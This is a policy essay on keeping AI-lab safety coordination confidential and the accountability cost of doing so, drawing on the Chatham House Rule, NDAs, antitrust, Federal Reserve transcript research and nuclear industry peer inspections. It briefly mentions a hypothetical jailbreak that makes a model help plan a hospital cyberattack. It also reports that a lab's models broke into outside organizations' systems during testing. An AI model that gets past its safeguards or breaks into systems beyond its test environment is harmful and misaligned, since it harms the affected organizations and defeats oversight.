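# Confidentiality in Safety Coordination Between AI Labs, and What It Costs Accountability

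## What is kept confidential, from whom, and why

In confidential safety coordination, people share information about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and agree to keep some of that information from everyone else. Most of them work for labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models), organizations that test the labs' models, or governments. The labs compete with one another, but a danger that one lab discovers may also be present in the others' models.

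Suppose a researcher at one lab finds a way to phrase requests that gets past her model's safeguards, so the model will help plan a cyberattack on a hospital. She tries a harmless version on two rival models, and it works on both. She could call her counterparts at the rival labs, inform a government agency, warn customers, publish, or keep quiet until her own lab has a fix. She probably asks a lawyer first, and the lawyer hesitates. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, in-house lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact other companies directly. If she shares the warning at all, it may well be only with a few people who have promised to keep it confidential.

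Defenders of confidentiality promises say the promises make people more willing to disclose failures, doubts and disagreements that could hurt them or their employers. But customers, regulators and the hospital know less as a result.

### The Chatham House Rule

The best-known promise of this kind is the Chatham House Rule, which Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, devised in 1927 and revised in 1992 and 2002. Under its current wording, people at a meeting are "free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else who took part.

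This allows a participant to publish everything she heard, provided that she does not reveal who spoke or who else was there. She may also say that the meeting took place. An earlier version on the institute's website (Chatham House, 2001) also forbade participants to mention that the information came from one of its meetings, but the current text does not. Organizers who want to prevent publication of the content itself need a stricter rule. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* uses the term "off the record" to mean that nobody may publish the information.

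The institute can expel a member or turn away a guest who breaks the Rule. Many other organizations that use the Rule have no sanction for breaking it, so there it depends on "being seen as morally binding", as Chatham House put it. The institute argues that people relax when they need not worry about being quoted, and will then voice opinions that their organizations may not share. So the Rule hides a speaker's identity from her own employer as well as from the public. The institute's explanation is plausible, but it is offered as common experience, without evidence. The Rule also protects speakers less in a small field. If only five companies could have made a certain admission, a reporter who hears an anonymous account of it has only five companies to consider.

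### Five things to hide

Participants can separately hide five things about an exchange: that it took place, who took part, what was said, who said it, and what came of it.

Even the existence of coordination is not always public from the start. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google had already been under way for several weeks when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, spoke about it in September 2026.

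In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend that organizers of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts keep confidential who said what. They are unsure whether organizers should also hide who attended, because secrecy lowers the political risk of attending but denies participants credit for it. One compromise is to name only some participants. They also suggest that organizers consider publishing a summary of the discussion afterwards. They concede that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways", but think the benefits outweigh this harm for expert talks, though perhaps not for meetings between governments.

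The result of coordination can be a repair, a postponed release, a joint statement or nothing. Participants can publish the result while hiding everything that led to it, as diplomats do with a communiqué. They can also describe a frank discussion without saying whether anyone acted on it.

### Whom the promise binds

The Chatham House Rule relies mainly on participants' conscience and concern for their reputation. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that binds the companies and people who sign it. A signatory who breaks it risks a lawsuit for damages and often losing a job or future access. The signatories can relax it whenever they all agree.

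Anthropic's Glasswing program gave selected partners access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could improve their defenses. The partners included about 50 companies and the Pentagon, according to Tech Brew. An Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* that there was never "a specific Glasswing NDA", but partners had asked for confidentiality and the agreements they signed provided for it. Anthropic later loosened the terms to let partners share their findings with other companies, the authorities and the press.

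A closed convening protects confidentiality by admitting only invited people and excluding the press and public. Attendees may have no duty to keep what they hear confidential, and the only consequence of sharing it may be that they aren't invited back. Organizers who want stronger protection can add the Chatham House Rule or an NDA.

Statutes can require officials to keep information confidential. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request a US federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of the law's exemptions applies. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that US Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would expand what the exemptions cover. Labs that agree to delay a model on security grounds would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, and the department would have to withhold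 the notice from the public "without discretion", so officials could not lawfully choose to release it. The bill sets no penalty for leaks, but under the older Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority faces up to a year in prison and dismissal.

### The reasons for secrecy, and whom they serve

The reason for confidentiality with the clearest public benefit is keeping information from attackers, who can use a description of an unrepaired flaw to exploit it. Researchers who find a flaw in someone's software typically allow 90 days for a repair before they publish. Once a repair exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before releasing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. A lab that keeps a flaw secret to protect the public can usually say what event will allow it to publish, but some knowledge, such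 as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, can't be patched and has no natural release date. Secrecy can also hamper defenders, and Anthropic gave the need to spread key information for defense as its reason for the looser Glasswing terms.

The reasons for protecting trade secrets are more mixed. A lab that explains a flaw in detail may also reveal how it trained the model, and Guest and colleagues expect some institutions to keep their people away from safety talks for that reason. Secrecy protects the lab's investment, and it may also protect the public if the same insight would help a careless developer build something dangerous. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it protects the public, and the lab has an interest in saying that it does.

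Confidentiality motivated by fear of legal liability serves the firm. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would not wait for one. A cautious lawyer will conclude that executives should say less. But a statement that hurts a company in court is also one that an injured person needs to win their case, and the public benefits from keeping it confidential only if the company then tells someone who can repair the damage.

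Antitrust law, under which those consumers sued, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain competition, such as agreements to fix prices or hold back a product. The law gives labs a reason not to talk to each other at all, since a secret meeting of competitors looks worse to an enforcer than an open one. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association of several large AI companies, has testified that antitrust concerns made its members cautious even about discussing how to recognize "distillation", the copying of a model by training another on its outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it. In 2014 federal agencies found that companies were similarly hesitant to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. Congress passed a law to protect such sharing the next year.

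Meserole's testimony and the 2014 finding appear in the Just Security essay, whose writers advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill and support the bill. Others doubt that the labs need so much help. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than they suggest. Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse.

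These objections apply mainly to agreements to slow down. Telling a rival about a flaw restricts nobody's output, so it is much easier to justify protecting. The bill covers both, but labs would have to notify the Justice Department of a joint delay, while they would not have to notify anyone if they only exchanged warnings.

The remaining reason for confidentiality is to avoid embarrassment. When a lab hides a failure from its customers because the failure looks bad, only the lab benefits. But the Chatham House Rule also exists to spare people embarrassment, and the public may benefit from it. A researcher who would never admit a mistake under her own name may admit it in a closed room, and other labs may then check for the same mistake. The argument that secrecy encourages candor depends on cases like this, where the researcher would otherwise say nothing.

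### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must report and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and challenge its answers before passing judgement. The actor then "may face consequences", such as a fine or bad publicity. The forum need not impose these itself; an ombudsman who exposes waste usually leaves the punishment to parliament. But consequences must be possible, because Bovens uses that possibility to distinguish accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". Transparency alone is not enough, because a company can publish a great deal without any forum scrutinizing it.

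Bovens wrote about European public officials, whereas a lab's possible forums are regulators, courts, legislators, reporters and customers, and much of what it tells them is voluntary. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during testing. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that at least two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic had notified the organizations earlier that week, but a spokesperson declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) who they were. The announcement informed the public about the break-ins, but the organizations' customers could not tell from it whether they were affected, and so had nothing to ask about.

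Each of the five kinds of secrecy interferes with accountability at a different point. If nobody outside knows that an exchange took place, the process cannot begin. If the content is secret, the forum lacks the information it needs; a legislator can still summon a lab's chief executive but cannot check the answers. If the participants' names are secret, the forum does not know whom to question or which interests were represented. The Chatham House Rule allows participants to share what was said but is meant to shield the speaker from consequences. If the result is secret, the forum cannot judge whether a lab that received a warning acted on it.

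The other participants in a closed exchange can hold a lab to account to some extent. Engineers from a rival lab will often ask better questions than a parliamentary committee would, but they can impose few consequences, and they have a reason to be lenient if their own model has the same flaw.

### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how the interests of labs and outsiders can differ. A lab considers telling a rival about a flaw in exchange for hearing about one of the rival's. Learning about the rival's flaw is worth 2 units to the lab, but if its own flaw becomes public, it loses 10 units through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. If the probability of a leak is *p*, the exchange is worth 2 − 10*p* to the lab, which is positive only if *p* is below 20%. At 5% the lab expects to gain 1.5 and shares, while at 30% it expects to lose 1 and says nothing. If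 the lab would lose only 4 from a leak that didn't name it, it would accept any risk below 50%.

This calculation leaves out everyone else and assumes that a flaw the lab keeps to itself stays secret. Suppose instead that, without the exchange, there is a 50% chance that an employee, a tester or a regulator will make the flaw public. The exchange comes with agreements that silence most of those people and reduce the chance to 5%. Suppose also that publicity would spare users 8 units of harm, because they could take precautions, while a quiet repair by both labs would spare them 3.

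Without the exchange, users can expect to be spared 4 units (half of 8). With it, they can expect to be spared 3.25 (95% of 3 plus 5% of 8), so they are worse off by 0.75. The lab's expected outcome improves by 6.5, from a loss of 5 to a gain of 1.5. Only 2 units of that improvement come from what the lab learned, and the other 4.5 come from its lower risk of exposure. Part of that 4.5 comes from escaping the consequences that Bovens's definition requires.

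If the chance of the flaw coming out by itself were only 10%, the exchange would help everyone, including users, who could expect 3.25 with it and 0.8 without it. Users break even when that chance is about 41%. The more likely employees, testers or regulators would have been to disclose the flaw, the more outsiders lose when an agreement silences them.

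## What happened when the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

Chatham House offers only common experience for its claim that people speak more freely in private. Transcripts from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, provide a way to test it. The committee's 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in Washington and the presidents of the Fed's 12 regional banks. They meet eight times a year behind closed doors, with staff present. All 19 join the discussion, and 12 vote. Until October 1993, most members believed that nobody outside would ever read their exact words. Then they learned that verbatim transcripts existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Anyone can now compare how members talked before and after they learned of the transcripts.

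### How the transcripts came to light

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) recounts how the transcripts of the Fed's policy committee came to light. Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members assumed that the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over the tapes, but first they typed up a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy. In 1993 Representative Henry B. Gonzalez, angry that the Fed was so opaque while sensitive information leaked to the markets, pressed it to be more open. Most members learned of the transcripts during a conference call on October 15.

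Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, told the House Banking Committee that members could not test half-formed ideas if those ideas would soon be public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless quickly agreed to release the old transcripts. From November 1993, members largely assumed that future transcripts would be published too, although the Fed did not formally commit to this until February 1995.

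The episode works well as a natural experiment because the change came from political pressure, not from how well the members' debates were going, and it surprised most of them. Members had thought the earlier meetings were private, so those transcripts record what they said without preparing it for the public.

### Whether members disagreed less

Greenspan's committee had a strong norm of consensus, so its votes are a poor guide to what members thought. The economist Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or argued for a lower or higher one. She recorded 1,205 preferences and found much more disagreement in the discussion than in the votes.

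In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used data of this kind from 72 meetings to compare dissent before and after the change, and found that members became more reluctant to voice it. Their 2004 working paper found this reluctance over both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's indication of where rates might go next.

The size of the fall is harder to estimate. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) uses an index that estimates how likely speakers are to dissent, based on their language. The index averaged 0.43 from 1976 to the autumn of 1993 and 0.24 from 1994 to early 2019, a drop of almost half. But it had been declining since the early 1980s, when no member expected publication, so publicity can explain only part of the drop. Hansen and his co-authors followed the 19 people serving in October 1993 over a shorter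 period and found no significant average change in dissent after allowing for the state of the economy.

They also object to simple before-and-after comparisons, because other changes could explain a quieter committee after 1993. The economy was changing, and new ideas about monetary policy were making discussions more technical everywhere. The Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections.

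### Newer and longer-serving members

To separate publicity from everything else that changed, Hansen and his co-authors compared members with each other. The public already has a fair idea of how competent a 20-year Fed veteran is, but it knows little about a newcomer. If members care about their reputations, publicity should change newcomers' behavior more. The equation is

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η·*Exp*ᵢₜ + φ·*D*ₜ·*Exp*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

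Here *y*ᵢₜ is some feature of what member *i* said at meeting *t*, such as how many numbers she cited. The term αᵢ captures her usual habits, and δₜ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. *Exp* is her years of work in the Fed system, including those before she joined the committee. *D* is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, φ, measures how much the effect of a year's experience changed once members expected publication. For numbers cited in the discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's count therefore rose by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, and this increase was about half the earlier average of 8.3.

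To measure what members talked about, which word counts don't reveal, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It sorted the vocabulary of the Greenspan-era transcripts into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, and estimated how much of each member's remarks concerned each topic. The researchers then identified the topics that best predicted dissent in Meade's data and used them to estimate how likely each member was to agree with Greenspan.

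They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic round, members present views they have prepared over several weeks. In the policy round, they respond to the chair's proposal. The table gives changes as percentages of the average before November 1993.

| | All members, economic round | All members, policy round | Newcomers relative to veterans, economic round | Newcomers relative to veterans, policy round |
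|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | Not estimated | No clear change | Not estimated | +3.5% |

In the economic round, newcomers cited more data and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. Hansen and his co-authors take this as a sign of better preparation, which they call discipline. In the policy round, newcomers asked fewer questions, spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and sided with Greenspan more, which the researchers call conformity. The chance of agreement was already near 86%, so the 3.5% increase adds about three percentage points. By that rough calculation, about a fifth of newcomers'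 dissents disappeared.

Both findings have weaknesses. When the researchers used Meade's own record of dissent instead of their estimate, newcomers still seemed to dissent less, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also ran a placebo test that treated October 1990 as the date of the change, and newcomers' use of numbers in the economic round appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change. That estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and the researchers dismiss it as noise, but it makes the best-known sign of better preparation less convincing. The corresponding result for the policy round seems more reliable, since the placebo estimate there was negative.

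To weigh preparation against conformity, the researchers measured influence. A newcomer's influence score rises when she talks about a topic and colleagues later take it up. By this measure, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured the similarity of two people's remarks. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, though they do not claim that monetary policy improved. The score also rises whether a colleague takes up a topic because the newcomer was right or in order to correct her.

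### Whether the advice got better

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to measure quality more directly. They built a mathematical model of the committee and fitted it to discussions from 1970 to 2008. In the model, a recommendation is correct if it favors tight money in a boom and loose money in a recession. They too found that publicity reduced dissent on average. But it also raised the overall chance that a member would make the correct recommendation, raising it in recessions while lowering it in booms.

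They doubt that better preparation is the main reason, because members have large staffs to do that work whether or not the discussions are public. In their account, members who expect outsiders to judge them hold back their personal leanings toward high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased. If so, some of the dissent that publicity suppressed had little value. The model assumes that every situation has one right answer, which simplifies the calculation, but central bankers don't usually experience meetings that way.

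Ortiz and Rodrigo reach a compatible result using a different method. They find that members expressed less disagreement after 1993, but that it was no less informative about future economic growth than the larger amount before. They caution that the earlier estimates are imprecise.

None of these studies can detect disagreements that members settled before the meeting. Governors cast 204 of the FOMC's 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only 4 of 76 from 1994 to 2013, according to figures in Calomiris (2020). Calomiris thinks members negotiate embarrassing disagreements away in advance. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents, who work in other cities, had fewer chances for such talks. Hansen and his co-authors got stronger results when they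 repeated their analysis without the governors, so private talks with Greenspan probably don't explain their findings about newcomers. The talks could still explain why governors rarely dissented after 1993, which would mean that part of the argument moved from meetings with public transcripts to unrecorded conversations.

Dissent also carried risks when discussions were secret. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) studied transcripts from 1966 to 1990, when members still thought their words were private. Howes and colleagues (2026) report that members who dissented had much less influence on policy at later meetings.

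### Publishing late

The FOMC now releases information in stages. It issues a short statement after each meeting and publishes minutes three weeks later. The minutes describe the range of views, mostly without naming who held them. The transcripts, which name every speaker, come out after five years with minor redactions.

Publishing after five years is a middle course between secrecy and immediate publication. Five-year-old remarks rarely move markets, so members can discuss a possible rate rise without pushing up market rates. Hansen and his co-authors argue that publication after such a delay influences members mainly because they still care whether future employers and colleagues will think they were good at the job. The delay therefore avoids most of the immediate harm of disclosure while still giving members a reason to prepare.

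The five-year delay in publishing transcripts also weakens accountability. Regional presidents serve five-year terms, so what a president says at meetings in one term becomes public only after that term has ended. Outsiders can judge her, but too late to affect her next reappointment. Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wants the Fed to publish transcripts and staff forecasts sooner for the sake of accountability, Koroes (2026) reports in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*. Until the transcripts are published, the public depends on what the committee chooses to release. In June 2026 the new chair, Kevin Warsh, cut the statement on interest rates to 132 words, from 341 in April, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Warsh's gamble*. Under the five-year rule, the transcript of that meeting will become public in 2031 at the earliest.

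An institution can also choose which part of a discussion to publish. The Bank of England's rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on another. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing only the transcripts of the prepared statements, after an eight-year delay. Hansen and his co-authors approve, because publicity should improve prepared statements but is more likely to harm free discussion.

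### How far this applies to AI labs

The law requires the FOMC to meet at least four times a year, so its members cannot respond to publicity by calling off the meetings. At worst, they can speak blandly or hold their discussions elsewhere. Labs that exchange warnings voluntarily, by contrast, can stop. The Fed's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether publicity would lead a lab to keep its knowledge to itself, which is the outcome defenders of confidentiality fear most.

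Candor among labs also differs from candor on the FOMC. Committee members receive the same staff briefing and see the same public data, and they disagree mainly about how to interpret it, so if one member keeps quiet, a colleague can still make the same argument. A lab that reports a failure in its model may be revealing something no one else in the room could have known, and its rivals may never learn of the failure if it keeps quiet.

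An FOMC member risks mainly her reputation, while a lab also risks lawsuits and lost customers. Delaying publication gives a lab only limited protection from lawsuits, because a court can order it to hand over its records before the agreed date. Publicity would probably make a lab's staff more guarded than it made central bankers. It might still improve their preparation, especially for written safety assessments, which resemble the FOMC's economic round more than its policy round.

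Five years is also a very long time in AI. In December 2026, a five-year rule would release discussions from December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Outsiders could then learn who had been right, but the models discussed would be long out of use. A six-month delay would give regulators and customers information they could act on, but it would also expose details that still mattered to competitors and courts. The Fed's transcripts don't show how people talk when the delay is that short.

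The FOMC's minutes may be a better model for labs than its transcripts. They appear quickly and report disagreement largely without names, somewhat as the Chatham House Rule allows. They are also useful to outsiders. Ortiz and Rodrigo found that accounting for disagreement that appeared in the minutes but not in the vote reduced errors in forecasts of economic growth by 4% to 6%, while the committee's official projections and its stated view of the risks added nothing. A regulator could learn from similar minutes of a meeting between labs that several participants doubted a safety test that the joint statement endorsed. But there are so few labs that leaving out names would often not hide who had spoken.

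## Nuclear operators' confidential inspections of one another

Nuclear power companies resemble AI labs more than central bankers do, because each company knows about failures that outsiders may never discover unless it reports them. American nuclear companies have inspected one another's plants confidentially since soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Most of what the inspectors wrote remains secret, but one set of warnings, about a plant where operators slept on duty, became public. Outsiders can compare those warnings with what the government and the public knew at the time.

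### How INPO began

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar valve failure 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards and to share operating experience from every plant. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit based in Atlanta. Every company that operates a US nuclear plant belongs to it.

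The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes why nuclear utilities accepted inspections by one another. After Three Mile Island, an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each utility had a stake in how the others behaved. The utilities also hoped to avoid stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill, gave a similar explanation for why nuclear power and aviation became safer, which was that neither voters nor the government would let such businesses continue if they had many accidents.

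### How an inspection works

INPO sends a team of its own staff and "peer evaluators" on loan from other plants. They watch people at work and compare what they see with a list of performance objectives, such as close supervision by managers. They write up each shortcoming as a finding with a recommendation, then present the findings to the utility's top executives at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. A plant with a poor rating gets a "progress check" visit, and its next full inspection comes early.

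INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant, so it applies pressure in other ways. At an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, it announces which plants have done best and worst, a method Rees describes as management by embarrassment. INPO's president can go over a plant manager's head to the chief executive, and over the chief executive's head to the board. The industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only utilities that let it see INPO's evaluations, and a bad rating can raise a utility's premiums. The NRC can also read the evaluations, but the public cannot see the reports or the ratings. INPO argues that plant staff and inspectors could not talk freely without this confidentiality.

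INPO also runs an exchange of warnings, which is closer to what AI labs mean by sharing safety information. When something goes wrong at a plant, INPO's analysts interview the workers and send all members a report on the causes. Since 1982 INPO has also given these reports to the NRC, on the understanding that the agency will not pass them on.

### Whether secrecy made plants safer

After well over 100 interviews, Rees concluded that INPO had transformed the industry. US reactors did become more reliable, producing about 56% of the electricity they were capable of in 1980 and about 91% in 2010. A plant that rarely breaks down is usually well run, but output is an imperfect measure of safety because a utility can also raise it by postponing a necessary shutdown. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the company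 postpone the inspection that revealed the hole, and neither the NRC nor INPO had noticed the corrosion.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Three Mile Island also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation recounts in *After Three Mile Island*, and the NRC keeps full-time inspectors at every plant. All the operators joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Even if researchers could isolate INPO's effect, they would not know whether secrecy contributed to it, because INPO has never published its ratings.

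A review that the nuclear utilities commissioned in 1985 recommended publicly naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. The industry debated this heavily, and it was the only recommendation in the review that the industry did not accept. In 1992 a National Research Council committee also recommended publicly identifying chronic poor performers, and threatening to cancel their insurance.

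INPO did not give Rees its documents, so he got them from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that must answer FOIA requests.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a 12-page letter marked "private & confidential", with a chronology of INPO's dealings with the company. Its president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC, and a copy in the agency's files bears a FOIA stamp. The table combines Pate's chronology with NRC records and a history that the activist group Three Mile Island Alert compiled largely from press reports.

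| Date | What INPO told the company in confidence | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | Improvement is slow, and managers avoid confronting poor work | – |
| January 1986 | Rating of 5; standards are "unacceptably low" | – |
| June–July 1986 | – | NRC fines the company $200,000 and tells a congressional committee that the plant is among the ten most hazardous in the country |
| November 1986 | Rating improves to 4 | Its chairman privately warns the chief executive |
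| March 1987 | – | Orders the plant to shut down |
| Autumn 1987 | Rating falls back to 5 | Rejects the company's claim that the problems are confined to the plant |

INPO recognized early that the plant was badly run. Its first warning in the table came some 17 months before the NRC's fine, and residents near the plant had no way to learn of it. By the summer of 1986 they could have read harsh criticism from the NRC, but in its annual report that June the agency also described the plant's operators as "well qualified individuals with a positive attitude", according to Three Mile Island Alert.

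However, INPO did not discover that the operators were sleeping. On the day of the shutdown, an NRC spokesman said the sleeping had been going on for at least five months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. It had therefore begun by about October 1986, when INPO's team visited and raised the plant's rating. Pate's chronology mentions no report of sleeping before the shutdown.

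The information came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. According to Pate's letter, they first complained to the utility's managers. When that failed, they went to the NRC, whose regional office received the information on March 24, 1987. A week later, the NRC ordered the plant to close. The engineers were outsiders on temporary contracts, and the operators resented them. If an agreement had stopped them from talking to the regulator, the plant might have kept running.

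The company withheld information from INPO even after the shutdown. In December 1987 INPO asked to see the company's interviews with people who had worked in the control room, and the company refused. Pate telephoned Austin and insisted that INPO, as a safety organization, had a right to know. After a long argument, Austin let one INPO manager read the material at the company's headquarters. It took up seven inches of shelf space, and no one had summarized it. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate concluded that the situation had been worse than the company had told INPO.

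INPO's inspectors, by contrast, were very frank with the company. Pate told the board that its executives had ignored years of warnings and made scapegoats of the operators, and that responsibility for one long-running labor problem fell "squarely in the office of the CEO". Confidentiality may have helped the inspectors speak plainly, although it did not make the people they were inspecting do the same. But INPO did not put "subjective" judgments in its evaluation reports, so in January 1985 the inspectors gave theirs to the chief executive in a separate note. One was that managers were unwilling to enforce standards. The insurer presumably had only the report, and so would have missed these judgments.

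Frank private criticism achieved little while the plant was running. The company reorganized and announced improvement programs, but INPO kept finding the same problems. The shutdown changed the company's incentives because replacement electricity cost it about $5 million a month. Pate's letter then added to the pressure, and this time he asked the company to show it to the NRC, the insurer and the utilities that co-owned the plant. Austin forwarded it on January 29, 1988, with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues", and resigned five days later. The chief executive, James Everett, retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert attributes both departures to INPO's criticism, which the press was quoting by then.

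The NRC later imposed a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times's *The Nation* (1989). Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, wanted to examine the company's plans before the reactors restarted in 1989, but spent months trying to persuade it to hand over information. In September 1988 his administration ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and the state got access to the confidential material only through a settlement the following February.

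Peach Bottom is a single, extreme case. INPO may have persuaded many other utilities to fix their plants before anyone outside noticed a problem, and those successes would have stayed secret. But at Peach Bottom, where management was determined to resist, INPO's methods worked only after a whistleblower and a regulator had intervened.

### Critical Mass and the missing testimony

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, filed a FOIA request for INPO's reports on safety incidents. FOIA does not cover private bodies such as INPO, so the group asked the NRC for them. The NRC refused, beginning a nine-year dispute. It cited the law's fourth exemption, which protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtains from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential".

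Under a 1974 precedent, *National Parks*, business information counted as confidential if its release was likely either to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in the future or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. Nobody argued that release would harm INPO competitively, so the case depended on whether it would limit the government's future access to information.

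In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court narrowed the dispute. Both sides accepted that INPO would keep writing the reports just as carefully, and sending them to its members, whether or not the public could read them. INPO threatened only to stop giving them to the NRC, but the NRC could order the plants' owners to hand them over. The remaining question was whether plant workers would tell INPO's analysts less if the public could read the reports.

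The judges found no good evidence that workers would speak less candidly if the reports were made public. INPO and NRC officials had predicted this in affidavits, which the panel dismissed as "self-interested speculations". The record contained "absolutely no testimony from working-level employees", and the judges could not tell whether the workers knew that the reports were confidential. The reports named no sources and already went to every nuclear utility in the country, some foreign ones, and various suppliers. Workers talked to the analysts knowing that their employers and federal regulators would review their comments.

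INPO and the NRC replied, reasonably, that workers might trust people in the industry to understand a speculative remark that the public would take out of context, and that they might not want to embarrass colleagues. An INPO executive also testified that an informed reader could sometimes work out who had been involved in an incident. The panel did not reject these arguments. It sent the case back to the trial court and suggested asking the workers.

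Nobody ever did, because all 11 judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and changed the rule. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a majority of seven kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must give the government, but held that information they give voluntarily is confidential if it is of a kind that the supplier "would customarily not" release to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them.

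Judge James Buckley, for the majority, reasoned that the government needs the information it compels companies to provide to be reliable, but when companies volunteer information, it needs them to keep doing so. They will probably stop if it discloses what they shared in confidence, which Buckley called "a matter of common sense". Even if he was right, his argument concerns INPO's willingness to share reports with the NRC and does not show that secrecy made any worker more candid, a question the new rule made irrelevant.

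The requesters warned that an agency and an industry could now keep information from the public by agreeing to make its submission voluntary. They alleged that this had already happened when the NRC gave up plans for much broader mandatory reporting after INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority did not decide whether that was true. It said that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

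Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented with three colleagues. She objected that a company could now make a category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. She also pointed out that the reports would have helped the public judge the NRC as well as the plants. Readers could have compared the hazards the agency knew about with its response. In terms of Bovens's definition of accountability, the ruling denied the public information about both the operators and the regulator that was supposed to hold them to account.

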